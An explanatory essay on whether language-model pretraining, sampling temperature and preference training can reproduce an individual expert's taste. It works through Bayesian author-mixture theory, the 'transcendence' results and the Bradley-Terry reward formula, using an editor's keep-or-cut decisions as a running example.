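# Can general AI training reproduce one expert's judgement?

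## The claim and what would count as reproducing a person's judgement

A large language model produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Developers train it on the writing of very many people and then tune it, often on ratings from many more. Many people infer that such a model reproduces typical judgement but not the taste of any particular person, especially an exceptional one.

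Suppose a magazine editor has kept twenty years of manuscripts marked with her changes, and her publisher gives the whole archive to a language model. A new article arrives that opens with a three-paragraph anecdote, which she would either keep or cut. The question is whether the model would make the same decision. Marginal notes that sound exactly like hers wouldn't settle this, because the model could write them and still keep an anecdote she would have cut. A cut that readers prefer to anything she would have done wouldn't settle it either.

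### How training works

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer takes a very large body of writing by many authors and adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, to make the text that came next at each point more probable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, gives an example of a pretrained model's output. Given the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, the pretrained Llama 3.1 405B supplies the right name and then continues with Jeb Bush, a law on internet gambling and the calendar for 2009, like several web pages stuck together.

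Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and it changes the weights again. Developers use it to teach a model to answer questions, and the publisher could use it on the editor's archive. In-context prompting does not change the weights. Someone pastes fifty of her edits into the prompt before the new article, and the model's predictions change because they depend on the text in the prompt. The effect lasts only as long as the edits stay there.

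In reinforcement learning, the model writes a complete answer, something scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score can come from people's ratings, from an automatic check (such as whether a program runs or a sum is right), or from a reward model, a second model that predicts which of two outputs people would rate higher. According to Lambert, fine-tuning on examples pushes a model towards particular next words, whereas preference training trains it to favour better kinds of response and avoid worse ones. Tülu 3 405B, which has gone through these later stages, answers the question about the president in two sentences and stops.

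Temperature is a setting that the user or developer picks when running the model. Suppose the model gives "cut" a probability of 0.6 and "keep" 0.4. At temperature $T$, it chooses each option with probability proportional to $p^{1/T}$, where $p$ is the option's original probability. It therefore cuts 60% of the time at temperature 1, about 69% of the time at 0.5, and every time at zero. So even if the people in the training data split 60–40, the model can give the majority's answer every time without further training.

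### The argument from pooling

In its strongest form the claim is a short chain, and different evidence bears on each link.

1. *The training data pool many people.* Nobody disputes this. The open matter is how much of each person survives in the pool. Writing often carries a byline, a subject and a manner, and a model predicts better if it uses them, so prediction is not the same thing as averaging. This is a matter for theory about what text prediction teaches.
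2. *The objective rewards matching the pool, in pretraining, or pleasing it, in reinforcement learning on ratings.* The mathematics of reward models bears on this, together with tests of what happens to minority tastes when many raters share one score.
3. *A model that does well on such an objective leaves out what is peculiar to one person.* This one is empirical. Blind reading experiments test it for an author's prose, chess records for a player's moves, and surveys for a respondent's answers. Benchmarks of research proposals test a neighbouring point, whether models share the judgement of experts as a group.
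4. *So the individual's taste is missing unless something restores it.* The candidates are the person's past work, placed in the prompt or used for fine-tuning, and refinement, meaning the person's own corrections, choices or ratings of what the model then produces. Small studies of single experts and trials with a person's feedback are the evidence here.

Something "missing" may be absent from the model or present but not yet drawn out, and the difference matters for the last link. Lambert favours what he calls the elicitation view, on which the later stages of training mostly draw out and amplify behaviour the model already learned in pretraining. If that is right, and if the model picked up something of how this editor works in pretraining, then training on a modest number of her edits could draw it out. A famous novelist's published work is likely to be in the pretraining data, but this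 editor's marked-up manuscripts sat in a filing cabinet. The model therefore has to learn whatever is peculiar to her in them from the archive, more or less from nothing.

Hiring better raters doesn't answer the argument either. If training reduces the opinions of a panel of distinguished editors to one score, the model learns what those editors like on the whole. That may be much better than what the public likes and still be wrong about the anecdote.

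### Who holds what

Nathan Lambert, the textbook's author, makes much of the case against current models in his newsletter, Interconnects. *Why AI writing is mid*, written when GPT-5 was OpenAI's current model, gives several reasons for their dull prose. Training balances style against many other aims, and style is hard to measure, so it tends to get less weight. Companies optimise for an average user, although users disagree about what good writing is. The people who create training data often earn a fixed sum per item, so a rich answer that takes longer to read reduces what they earn for their time. Companies also train models to stay neutral, whereas the best writers have opinions.

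Lambert does not think any of this is inevitable, though. He believes a company could train a great writing model but that none has a commercial reason to, since it would mean giving up some ability in mathematics and coding. He points to GPT-4.5, which wrote slightly better prose but disappeared soon after launch because it was slow and uneconomic. He also doubts that even a well-funded attempt would come close to the best human writers within a few years. His essay is fairly direct support for the second link in the chain, from someone who has trained models, but it also suggests that the conclusion may not be permanent.

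Lemmer-Webber (2026), in *But where does taste come from?*, is blunter. People who hope to live by their taste while a machine does the work like to cite the record producer Rick Rubin or Steve Jobs, neither of whom made things with their own hands. Lemmer-Webber replies that Rubin and Jobs chose among practitioners who had exceptional taste themselves, whereas for someone who directs a language model, "Your practitioner is the averages." Lemmer-Webber argues that taste comes from practice, including failures and lucky accidents, and that heavy use of AI wears it away. The evidence for that last point is one blogger who, after a year of reading model output every day, admitted to being unsure whether the models wrote like the blogger or the blogger wrote like the models. Lemmer-Webber doesn't test the statement about averages, which assumes the pooling argument's conclusion.

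Prominent people hold the view that Lemmer-Webber is attacking. Nguyen (2026), in *Why We Like Things*, an essay on the technology industry's interest in taste, quotes Paul Graham, a founder of the start-up investor Y Combinator, saying that taste will matter more once anyone can make anything, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman calling it "a new core skill." Nguyen also reports the literary scholar Leif Weatherby's reply that language models already contain judgements of taste, from the literary criticism in their training text to the numerical ratings people give their responses. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks taste is exclusively human, but it is much less useful to the editor, because the judgements Weatherby lists are other people's.

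Su (2026), in *"Taste" Will Not Save You*, thinks that taste will give most people no lasting protection. Su compares it to "prompt engineering", the skill of wording requests to a model, which commentators took for a durable profession until models stopped needing careful wording. Su writes that some people use "taste" for whatever AI cannot yet do, and others for a human essence that no machine could have by definition. People who use the word more definitely usually mean knowing what the mass of customers will love. Su doubts that most people are better at this than AI, but grants that someone with the taste of Steve Jobs would become more valuable.

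I expect Su and the pooling argument could both be right, even though they look opposed, because pooled ratings measure mass appeal.

 

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, takes a position between these. Its *When AI builds itself* lists research taste (choosing which problems matter, which results to trust, when to give up on an approach) as an area where people have the advantage "for now", and suggests that models may eventually acquire it, as they have other abilities they once lacked.

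### Exceptional work and personal difference

Most of these statements concern exceptional work, meaning work near the top in quality, whoever produced it. The editor's publisher is asking about personal difference, meaning how one person's choices differ from those of comparable people, whether or not those choices are better. Work can easily show one of these qualities without the other.

Some excellent editors make the cuts that nearly any competent colleague would make given enough time, and they miss fewer. A model could match such an editor by being good at editing. Another excellent editor may have built a magazine on long, wandering openings that every colleague would have cut. A model of good editing in general would get those openings wrong, and they are what made the magazine worth reading. A mediocre editor can also have very distinctive taste. He strikes out every semicolon,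 moves the weather into the first sentence and rejects anything in the present tense. These habits don't improve the articles, but anyone who has worked with him for a month can predict what he will do, and a model that improves on his edits has failed to reproduce him. A model of the typical editor is enough to reproduce a mediocre editor with ordinary habits.

The pooling argument is about how much a person's judgement differs from other people's, so it gives no special reason to think that high quality is out of reach. The man with the semicolons should be harder for a general model to imitate than the excellent but conventional editor, though a few examples of his work would probably fix that, since his rules are so simple.

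A person's style is how their work reads or looks, and their judgement is which options they would choose, keep or reject. A model can reproduce one without the other. With only an editor's style, it might write "Lose this, we get it" in her clipped voice beside a paragraph she would have kept. With only her judgement, it might produce a bare list of the same cuts she would make. A model with both would write notes that sound like hers and put them where she would. An ordinary chatbot that politely praises an anecdote she would cut has neither.

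Several recent tests of "taste" in AI measure only quality. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) give a model or a human expert a fixed research problem, let each propose experiments to the same coding agent, and count how much computing each needs to reach a given score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half the computing of the best expert attempt (a multiplier of 2.3, 95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The multiplier would be the same whether or not the expert would have run any of the model's experiments.

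Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, come closer to studying a single person's judgement. They showed 19 models summaries of 22 papers by the political economist Jim Snyder, asked for new study proposals, and had graders compare these blind with condensed versions of Snyder's papers. Graders judged the designs of almost all frontier models released since January 2026 to be better than Snyder's, but mostly found the models' research questions less valuable. The human graders also did not consistently agree on whose questions were better, so "a better question than Snyder's" may not be a well-defined target. Hall and Myers did not ask the models to predict which question Snyder would pursue next, which would still be a well-defined target.

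In a test by Anthropic, the aim of reproducing a researcher's judgement conflicts with the aim of improving on it. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken a detour, and showed models the work up to that point. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had proposed the better next step. The best model's share of wins rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. Anthropic notes that the choice of moments favours the model. A model could win only by departing from what the researcher did, so a perfect copy of the researcher would have scored badly.

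A benchmark can also use experts' preferences as the answer key. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) does this for research proposals in AI safety. The researchers who score the proposals discuss their disagreements and then revise their scores, which makes the key more reliable but also moves it further from any one researcher's taste.

### How much of taste is personal

If people mostly agreed, losing the individual would cost little. Psychologists have measured this by having people rate the same things twice. Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, asked 95 women to rate 100 abstract paintings and 100 male faces on a seven-point scale, and to do it again a week later. Half rated by their own taste and half by what they thought others would like. The repetition makes it possible to split the variation in the ratings into parts.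 Some of it belongs to the picture, because everyone tends to rate that picture high or low; this is shared taste, $V_S$. Some belongs to the pairing of person and picture and recurs a week later; this is private taste, $V_{J \times S}$. The rest is mostly noise and differences in how people use the scale. The private share of stable taste is then

$$\frac{V_{J \times S}}{V_{J \times S} + V_S}$$

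When women rated by their own taste, the share due to individual taste was 1.342 / (1.342 + 0.460), or 74%, for paintings and 36% for faces. Counting each woman's general tendency to rate high or low as part of her taste raises these shares to 79% and 44%.

*Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* makes a similar comparison for other judgements. The correlations below run from 0 (no relation) to 1 (perfect agreement).

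| Judgement | Between two people | Same person, asked again | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender of unfamiliar faces | 0.79 | 0.87 | *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* |
| Attractiveness of faces | 0.48–0.58 | 0.80 | Leder and colleagues |
| Dominance of faces | 0.37 | 0.62 | *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* |
| Liking of abstract paintings | 0.19–0.21 | 0.71 | Leder and colleagues |

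Judgements of gender vary little from person to person, but judgements of abstract paintings are mostly personal. The variances that Leder and colleagues report imply that a model that knew the average opinion of every painting perfectly would correlate at about 0.43 with one woman's ratings, while a model that knew her own stable taste perfectly would reach about 0.86. For faces, the two figures are about 0.71 and 0.89. The average ratings were still very reliable (0.92 for the paintings, where 1 is perfect), so a group's average opinion can be stable even when it fits hardly anyone in the group.

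*Consensus and contention in beauty judgment* also calls it a common finding that individual taste explains at least half the variance in aesthetic judgement, and *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* puts that share at 59% to 75%, depending on the kind of voice. But the women in Vienna were not art experts; they answered about a third of the questions on an art quiz correctly. Professional editors share a training and a market, so they probably agree with one another much more than students do about abstract paintings.

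### Two tests of success

A model of a particular person should therefore pass two tests. It should beat the population baseline, the score from predicting what people in general, or people of the same type, would do. The margin over that baseline is the individual gain. It should also approach the person's test-retest consistency, which is how often the person gives the same answer when asked again later.

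Suppose a model agrees with the editor on 80% of decisions to keep or cut. That sounds impressive. But suppose a model of the typical magazine editor, with no information about her, already agrees with her 78% of the time, and that she repeats 82% of her own choices when she sees the same articles a few months later. The individual gain is two points. The distance from baseline to consistency is four, so the model has closed half of it:

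$$\frac{80 - 78}{82 - 78} = 0.5$$

If the baseline were 55% and consistency were unchanged, the same headline figure of 80% would represent an individual gain of 25 points and close 93% of the gap.

Small gaps are also hard to measure. Over 500 decisions, the standard error on a score of 80% is about 1.8 points, which is nearly as large as the gain in the first case. Few experts have 500 recorded decisions of one kind.

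The editor's baseline should be other editors of similar magazines. Against a baseline of the general public, a model that had learned only how editors behave would seem to have reproduced her judgement. Comparing models with one another doesn't show whether one has reproduced her judgement either. Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) report in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* that language models often misrepresent individuals, and that their own fine-tuned model predicts individual behaviour up to 28.4% better than leading general ones. That figure measures improvement over other models, not over a population baseline.

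Predicting a group's average judgement can be mistaken for predicting the judgements of its individual members. *TasteBench* (2026) scores models by how often they rank two food products as a panel of consumers does on average. The median panelist agreed with the rest of the panel on 65.0% of pairs, and the best model on 66.1% of comparable pairs, so the model predicted the panel slightly better than a typical member did. But the model was scored against the panel's average, and the panelists agreed with one another very little. *BehaviorBench* (2026) measures predictions of both populations and individuals. Fine-tuning on records of human behaviour improved predictions of how answers spread across a population by 46% to 63%, but improved predictions of individual answers by only 4.0% to 12.3%.

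Test-retest consistency is a useful comparison but not a strict upper limit, because a model could predict an expert's answers more often than she repeats them. If the editor has a settled preference about every passage but acts against it one time in ten, through tiredness or haste, she will agree with herself 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. A model that always named her settled preference would be right 90% of the time. On that assumption, the model at 80% has gained two of a possible twelve points. Memory can also inflate test-retest consistency, because a person who recalls an earlier answer may repeat it for that reason alone.

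People's consistency also varies with the kind of question. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), in a later version that uses Claude Opus 5.5, compares 200 people with simulations built from interviews with them. After two weeks, the people gave the same answer to 80% of items from the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey, but only 58% of items in a personality questionnaire, and made the same choice in 53% of economic games. The simulations, run twice, repeated themselves 96%, 92% and 89% of the time, respectively. This consistency doesn't show that the simulations resemble the people, because a program that gave everyone the majority's answer would repeat itself every time.

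## Theory: what predicting text teaches a model about one author

Pretraining pushes a model to take the writer into account, because doing so predicts text better than ignoring who wrote it. The mathematics of pretraining therefore doesn't support the third step in the pooling argument, that a model trained to match a crowd leaves out whatever is peculiar to one member. However, the push can be extremely weak for someone who wrote only a tiny fraction of the training data.

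### The objective and its ideal solution

Developers score a model in pretraining by its cross-entropy loss. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. Training adjusts the model's weights to minimize the average loss.

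Suppose that after some stretch of text a fraction $q$ of writers continue with "reject" and the rest with "accept". A model that gives "reject" the probability $p$ has an average loss of

$$-q\ln p-(1-q)\ln(1-p)$$

which is lowest when $p=q$. If 30% of writers reject, the model does best by predicting 30%. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, give the general result: the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match those of the data after every possible context.

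The right probabilities after a passage depend on who probably wrote it. Let $w_a$ be author $a$'s share of the training text and $x$ the passage so far. The ideal prediction for the next token $y$ is then

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_a p(a\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,a),\qquad p(a\mid x)=\frac{w_a\,p(x\mid a)}{\sum_b w_b\,p(x\mid b)}$$

The first formula weights each author's probability of writing $y$ by the probability that this author wrote the passage. The second is Bayes' rule, which gives more weight to authors who wrote a lot and to authors for whom the passage is typical. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) uses the same derivation to explain why a model can pick up a task from examples in its prompt. In that paper, a hidden "concept" that runs through a whole document takes the place of the author. If a model's predictions match the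 data, they also match the first formula, whether or not the model contains a list of authors.

Such a mixture preserves the differences between authors instead of averaging them. If half the authors write eight-word sentences and half write thirty-word sentences, the ideal model produces some documents with short sentences and some with long ones, rather than documents with nineteen-word sentences, which nobody writes.

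Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, tested this on an invented encyclopedia written by three types of author, each responsible for a third of the articles. The first two types believed different sets of statements, and the third believed both sets, contradictions included. A small network learned to predict 10,000 of these articles, which weren't labelled by author type. Of the new articles it generated, 31% fitted the first type, 33% the second, and 36% only the third. Halfway through an article, a simple readout of the network's internal state identified the type of author 98% of the time. The generated articles contradicted one another, so no single set of beliefs describes the network, but each article read like the work of one type of author. Because each type wrote so much of the encyclopedia, the experiment is weak evidence about somebody who wrote a millionth of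 it.

### From the crowd to one author

Suppose a critic, X, wrote 1% of the training text. X would reject a certain manuscript with probability 0.9, and everyone else would reject it with probability 0.3. If the text doesn't indicate who is deciding, the ideal model predicts rejection with probability 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.3 = 0.306. X's opinion raises the prediction by 0.6 percentage points.

Now put a passage into the context that is 20 times likelier under X than under the others. The weight on X becomes

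$$\frac{20\times 0.01}{20\times 0.01+0.99}=0.168$$

and the predicted probability of rejection is 0.168 × 0.9 + 0.832 × 0.3 = 0.40. A second, independent passage of equal strength raises the combined ratio to 400.

| Context | Weight on X | Predicted rejection | Output at temperature zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clue | 1% | 31% | Accept |
| One passage | 17% | 40% | Accept |
| Two passages | 80% | 78% | Reject |

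At temperature zero, a user would see no change from the first passage, but the second reverses the verdict. The verdict changes when the weight on X passes one third, which requires a combined ratio of about 50.

A single passage can produce a ratio of twenty to one because losses add up over tokens and the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.0. A 300-token passage reaches that ratio if its loss is lower under X's probabilities than under the crowd's by an average of 0.01 per token. Differences of this kind are measurable. Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, trained a separate copy of GPT-2, a small early language model, from scratch on each of eight authors. Each copy predicted unseen text by its own author better than text by the others. The ratios from different passages multiply only if the passages are independent. If two passages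 discuss the same obscure opera, everyone who writes about opera gains weight from the first, and the second adds less.

Current models can identify individuals in this way. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text, without web access, a list of candidates or writing samples, and asked who wrote it. Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55% of 15,000 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor their authorship had ever been public. A review's subject also narrows down who could have written it, so the result doesn't depend on style alone, but the model had only the text and what it had learned in training. When it reported a confidence of 25% or more, it named the right author 87% of the time.

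A prompt can also name the person. *SoK* (2023), a survey of what language models memorise, describes a model's writing style as a mixture with one component per author, and suggests that asking the model to answer in a named author's style might be enough to isolate that author's component.

X's rarity matters little to an ideal predictor. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) sets out a theorem for mixtures that include the true source. Over an endless text, the expected total error of the mixture's predictions is at most $\ln(1/w)$, where $w$ is the source's starting weight and each error is measured by the squared Hellinger distance (a standard distance between two sets of probabilities). For X that limit is 4.6. Predicting 0.306 when X's own probability is 0.9 counts as an error of 0.42, so on average the mixture can make only about eleven errors that large. For somebody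 who wrote a millionth of the text, the limit is 13.8, three times as high.

A real model must first learn X's habits, and X's rarity is a far bigger problem there. Once the context has identified X, predicting a probability of 0.3 instead of 0.9 adds 0.79 to the average loss on each such decision. Averaged over everyone's decisions, this adds about 0.008 if X wrote 1% of the text, but only 0.0000008 if X wrote a millionth. In the second case, a model of limited size can almost certainly lower its loss more by learning something else.

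The results from Desai and colleagues fit this. They asked Claude Opus 5.5 how familiar it was with various writers and then gave it their work. It named the writer for 92% of stories by writers it had rated as well known, 20% of stories by those it had rated as moderately familiar, and none of 91 stories by those it had rated as unknown.

### What the context can't supply

The sum has no term for the magazine editor whose marked-up manuscripts sat in a filing cabinet. Xie and colleagues and the theorem on rare sources both assume that the mixture contains the true source. When it doesn't, the weight goes to the sources that resemble her. A weighted average also can't fall outside the range of the values it averages. If nobody in the training data would cut a particular anecdote with a probability above 0.7, the mixture can't give more than a 0.7 probability that she would cut it, even if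 she would cut it every time.

The journalist Kelsey Piper describes something similar in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*. Claude Opus 4.7 named her as the most likely author of 125 words from an unpublished draft. When she tried messages by a friend who has little public writing, it named two other members of the same chat channel, one of them Piper herself. She suggests that people pick up habits of style from the people around them. A reader of the article suggested instead that Piper's record of setting AI models this puzzle makes her a good guess whenever somebody sets it. In the formula, the request itself would then raise her starting weight. A handful of trials can't separate the two explanations, and both could be true.

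When there is little context, the prediction stays near the crowd's, and early evidence can make it worse. Riechers and colleagues trained networks on sequences of coin flips, each produced by one coin from a bag of coins with different biases, and then showed them flips from a fair coin. The loss rose at first, because a single head or tail suggests a biased coin, and fell only after more flips. How quickly context identifies the source depends on how the sources differ. A mention of Mr Wonka rules out the Harry Potter books at once, whereas two coins with similar biases take many flips to tell apart. With very many coins, the remaining excess uncertainty halves each time the number of flips doubles. Two editors with different house styles can probably be told apart quickly, while two who differ only in how much anecdote they tolerate probably take longer.

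Recognising X isn't enough to predict X's verdict either. The formula also requires $p(y\mid x,a)$, X's own probability of rejecting the manuscript, which the model can learn only from text that bears on it. Suppose X published many essays but never wrote about other people's manuscripts. The context could push the weight on X to 99%, but if the model had filled in X's missing habits from the crowd, it would still put the probability of rejection at 30%. An editor's marginal notes raise the same difficulty, since they can identify her without explaining her cuts. Desai and colleagues' result with the conference reviews is impressive, but identifying a reviewer is a different task from predicting what that reviewer would think of another paper.

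Recorded decisions help more directly. X is three times as likely as the others to reject a manuscript of the kind in the example, and one-seventh as likely to accept it. On average, each decision by X multiplies the odds in X's favour by about 2.2, so around five decisions would bring the weight on X to one third. That assumes everyone else is alike, but in reality a run of rejections raises the weight on every strict critic. This does no harm when the strict critics agree, but the decisions that matter for reproducing X are those on which they disagree.

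Actual models may also differ from the ideal mixture. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) raises the possibility that a language model selects the single most probable hypothesis about its source instead of averaging over all of them. The difference could be large. Suppose "everyone else" in the example consists of 99 people who start at 1% each. After one passage, X's 17% is far more than anyone else's share, so a model that selected one person would predict rejection at 90%, compared with 40% from averaging. This model would imitate X much better if it had picked the right person, but its predictions would be badly wrong if it hadn't.

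### Temperature as a majority vote

A model can predict people well without doing a task well. Levine points out in *Offline RL and Large Language Models* that a model trained only on text rates the right answer to a maths problem as likelier than a wrong one only because people typed it more often. It seems, then, that the model can't do better than the people who wrote its training text. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) show when this limit holds and when a model can exceed it.

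In one theoretical setup, several experts answer questions, and each answer earns a reward based on how good it is. Each question goes to an expert picked at random. If a model learns the resulting data perfectly, its probabilities are the plain average of the experts' probabilities. At temperature 1, its expected reward is therefore the average of theirs, which can't exceed the best expert's.

This changes at temperature zero, where the model always chooses its most probable answer. When each question went to a random expert, that is the answer the experts give most often, so choosing it amounts to a plurality vote. With many options, the winner may have far less than half the votes. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model beats the best expert at sufficiently low temperatures exactly when this most common answer earns more reward than the best expert does.

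In the simplest case, one expert picks at random among all the options a fraction $\rho$ of the time and gives the best answer otherwise. With ten options and $\rho=0.5$, the expert gives the best answer with probability 0.5 + 0.5/10 = 0.55 and each of the others with probability 0.05. A model that learned only from this expert's answers is right every time at temperature zero, because it always gives the most probable answer.

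With many experts, each can be far weaker. Suppose five experts each know a different fifth of the subject and guess among ten options everywhere else. Each is right 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 28% of the time. On any question, one expert knows the answer and four guess, so the model gives the right answer a probability of 28% and each wrong answer 8%. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most probable answer, so it is again right every time.

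Zhang and colleagues tried this with chess. They trained small models on the written moves of games from Lichess, an online chess server, without giving them the rules, a view of the board or the players' ratings. One model learned only from games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. Each then played 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three of its levels, and forfeited a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models reached about 1500, well above anyone they had learned from. As the theory predicts, they did not do so at temperature 1.

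The gain came from a few positions. Lowering the temperature raised the 1000 model's estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. Weak players often play reasonably until they blunder at a critical moment, and if they blunder in different ways, the sensible move is still the most common one. The model whose training games went up to 1500 did not improve on its players. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to less variety among the moves in its training games in common positions. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 with added noise, but that a player rated 1500 isn't a noisy version of one rated 2000. This explanation is plausible, but it is based on three models and has not been demonstrated. They describe the effect as removing errors, not as finding moves that no human expert could have found.

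The experiment measured playing strength. Predicting a named player's moves requires a model fitted to that player's games, and the vote makes those moves harder to predict.

### Which errors cancel, and what goes with them

A vote removes errors only when the voters make different mistakes. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested this with simulated experts who wrote about a fictional world and were each right about some facts and wrong about others. When each expert knew only 20% of the facts but their mistakes were independent, a model trained on the writing of 100 experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature zero. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to 20%.

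Real people share misconceptions, and a vote preserves those. Abreu and colleagues show that a model can still do better than its sources if people write more about what they know. Take a lawyer and a cryptographer who are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% in the other's. Over an even mix of questions, each scores 60%. If they write equally about everything, so does a model of the two at temperature 1. If each writes 90% of the text in their own field, the model scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 84%, with no vote at all. The general condition for two experts $a$ and $b$ is

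$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_x(a)-r_x(b))\,(g(a\mid x)-g(b\mid x))\big]>0$$

where $r_x$ is how well an expert does on question $x$ and $g$ is the probability that text on $x$ comes from that expert. Whoever is better on a question must, on the whole, also be the one who writes about it. This is the same weighting by context that let the model find X.

Abreu and colleagues also describe how a model can combine what different people know. They asked questions that required two facts when no single expert knew both. The model answered 34% correctly, compared with 20% for simple shortcuts, and over 60% when it wrote out the intermediate step. This slightly weakens the limit on imitating people absent from the training data. A model might combine one person's impatience with anecdotes and another's fondness for weather, and so match the tastes of an editor it never encountered. But the experiment tested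 facts, which have right answers and fit together in regular ways, and it isn't clear that tastes do.

The vote works against both exceptional work and personal difference. Suppose the last paragraph of an article reveals that its argument depends on the opening anecdote. Of the editors who handle such articles, 30% notice this and keep the anecdote. At temperature zero, the model cuts it every time if the other 70% all cut it out of the same trained habit, but keeps it every time if they make seven different mistakes, 10% each. The editors are equally good in both cases, so the outcome depends on whether their mistakes are similar.

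Both arrangements preserve personal taste poorly. The calculation uses only the weight behind each choice, so it treats one person's mistake and one person's preference the same way. It removes the long, wandering openings that made a magazine worth reading, along with the typing errors. A model can therefore outperform every contributor, but for the same reason it loses what was distinctive about each of them.

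This reverses once the context identifies one person. If the model is certain that X is deciding, it matches a fresh decision by X 82% of the time at temperature 1 and 90% at temperature 0, the same as for the editor who acts against her settled preference one time in ten. Low temperature now removes X's inconsistency and leaves the preference. This is also one reason simple statistical models have sometimes outperformed the expert they copy. The calculation covers a single decision, and over a long task early mistakes can lead to later ones.

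### Where "average" is the right word

Lemmer-Webber described a person using a language model as directing "the averages". That accurately describes the probabilities inside an ideal pretrained model, if the average is weighted and the weights shift with every sentence of context. It also accurately describes the quality of the output at temperature 1, when everyone contributes equally on every question. If a bare request gives no clue about who is deciding, a prediction for X will be close to a prediction for anybody.

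The claim that pooled training averages away individual taste is wrong about the output, because a model can't print an average of "accept" and "reject". At temperature 1 it gives one answer that somebody might have given. At temperature 0 it gives the most common answer, which can be better than any contributor's usual standard or can be a shared mistake. Given enough text by an author who was well represented in training, its answer need not be the crowd's. So the claim fails for a famous critic with a long published record of verdicts. It mostly holds for an editor whose decisions are in a filing cabinet, until somebody gives them to the model.

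A chatbot, however, no longer draws from the whole crowd by default. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that pretraining produces a model that can simulate a vast range of people and characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. They are unsure how complete this account is. If it is roughly right, a chatbot asked to judge a manuscript gives the Assistant's verdict, and the Assistant's tastes depend on what the later training rewarded.

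## Theory and tests: what reinforcement learning does to differences in taste

If people split 60–40 over whether to cut an anecdote, an ideal pretrained model predicts 60–40. Reinforcement learning on the same people's ratings can turn that into 98–2. The pooling argument is strongest here, but how much of the disagreement is lost depends on what the developer chooses to reward and how far they let the reward move the model.

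### From comparisons to a score

Raters usually see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers turn these picks into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. Each output gets a score $r$, and the probability that a rater prefers A to B is

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}$$

Only the gap between the scores matters, because the odds that a rater prefers A are $e^{r_A-r_B}$. Suppose edit A cuts the anecdote and edit B keeps it. If 60% of raters prefer A, the odds are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and the fitted gap is $\ln 1.5$, or about 0.41. A reward model learns to assign such scores, even to outputs that no rater has seen.

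The gap would also be 0.41 if every rater wavered and picked A six times in ten. A weak preference shared by all raters therefore produces the same score as a panel in which 60% always cut and 40% always keep. Lambert, in the lecture *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, says this single number also combines helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste with the rater's culture and the interface the rater used. The theorem that would justify a single score assumes stable and consistent preferences, and Lambert thinks raters' preferences meet essentially none of its conditions.

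With three options, the one that pooled ratings favour may not be the majority's first choice. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) cites a result that pooling raters with different criteria amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point for every option a voter ranks below it. Suppose 60 editors rank cutting the anecdote first, trimming it second and keeping it whole third, while another 40 rank trimming first, keeping second and cutting third. Trimming gets 140 points, cutting 120 and keeping 40. The reward model therefore scores trimming highest, although 60 of the 100 editors would have cut the anecdote.

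### From a score to a model

The developer then trains the model to earn high scores without straying too far from where it started. Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, a survey of these methods, gives the usual target: the average reward, minus a constant $\beta$ times a penalty for departing from the original model's probabilities. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a short proof that exactly one set of probabilities maximises this target:

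$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_0(y')\,e^{r(y')/\beta}}$$

Here $\pi_0(y)$ is the original probability of output $y$, and the sum in the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one. For two options, A and B, the new odds of A over B are the original odds multiplied by $e^{(r_A-r_B)/\beta}$. If the reward gap $r_A-r_B$ is $\ln 1.5$, the multiplier is $1.5^{1/\beta}$.

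| $\beta$ | Multiplier on the odds of A | Starting from 50:50 | Starting from 60:40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 60:40 | 69:31 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 69:31 | 77:23 |
| 0.1 | 57.7 | 98:2 | 99:1 |

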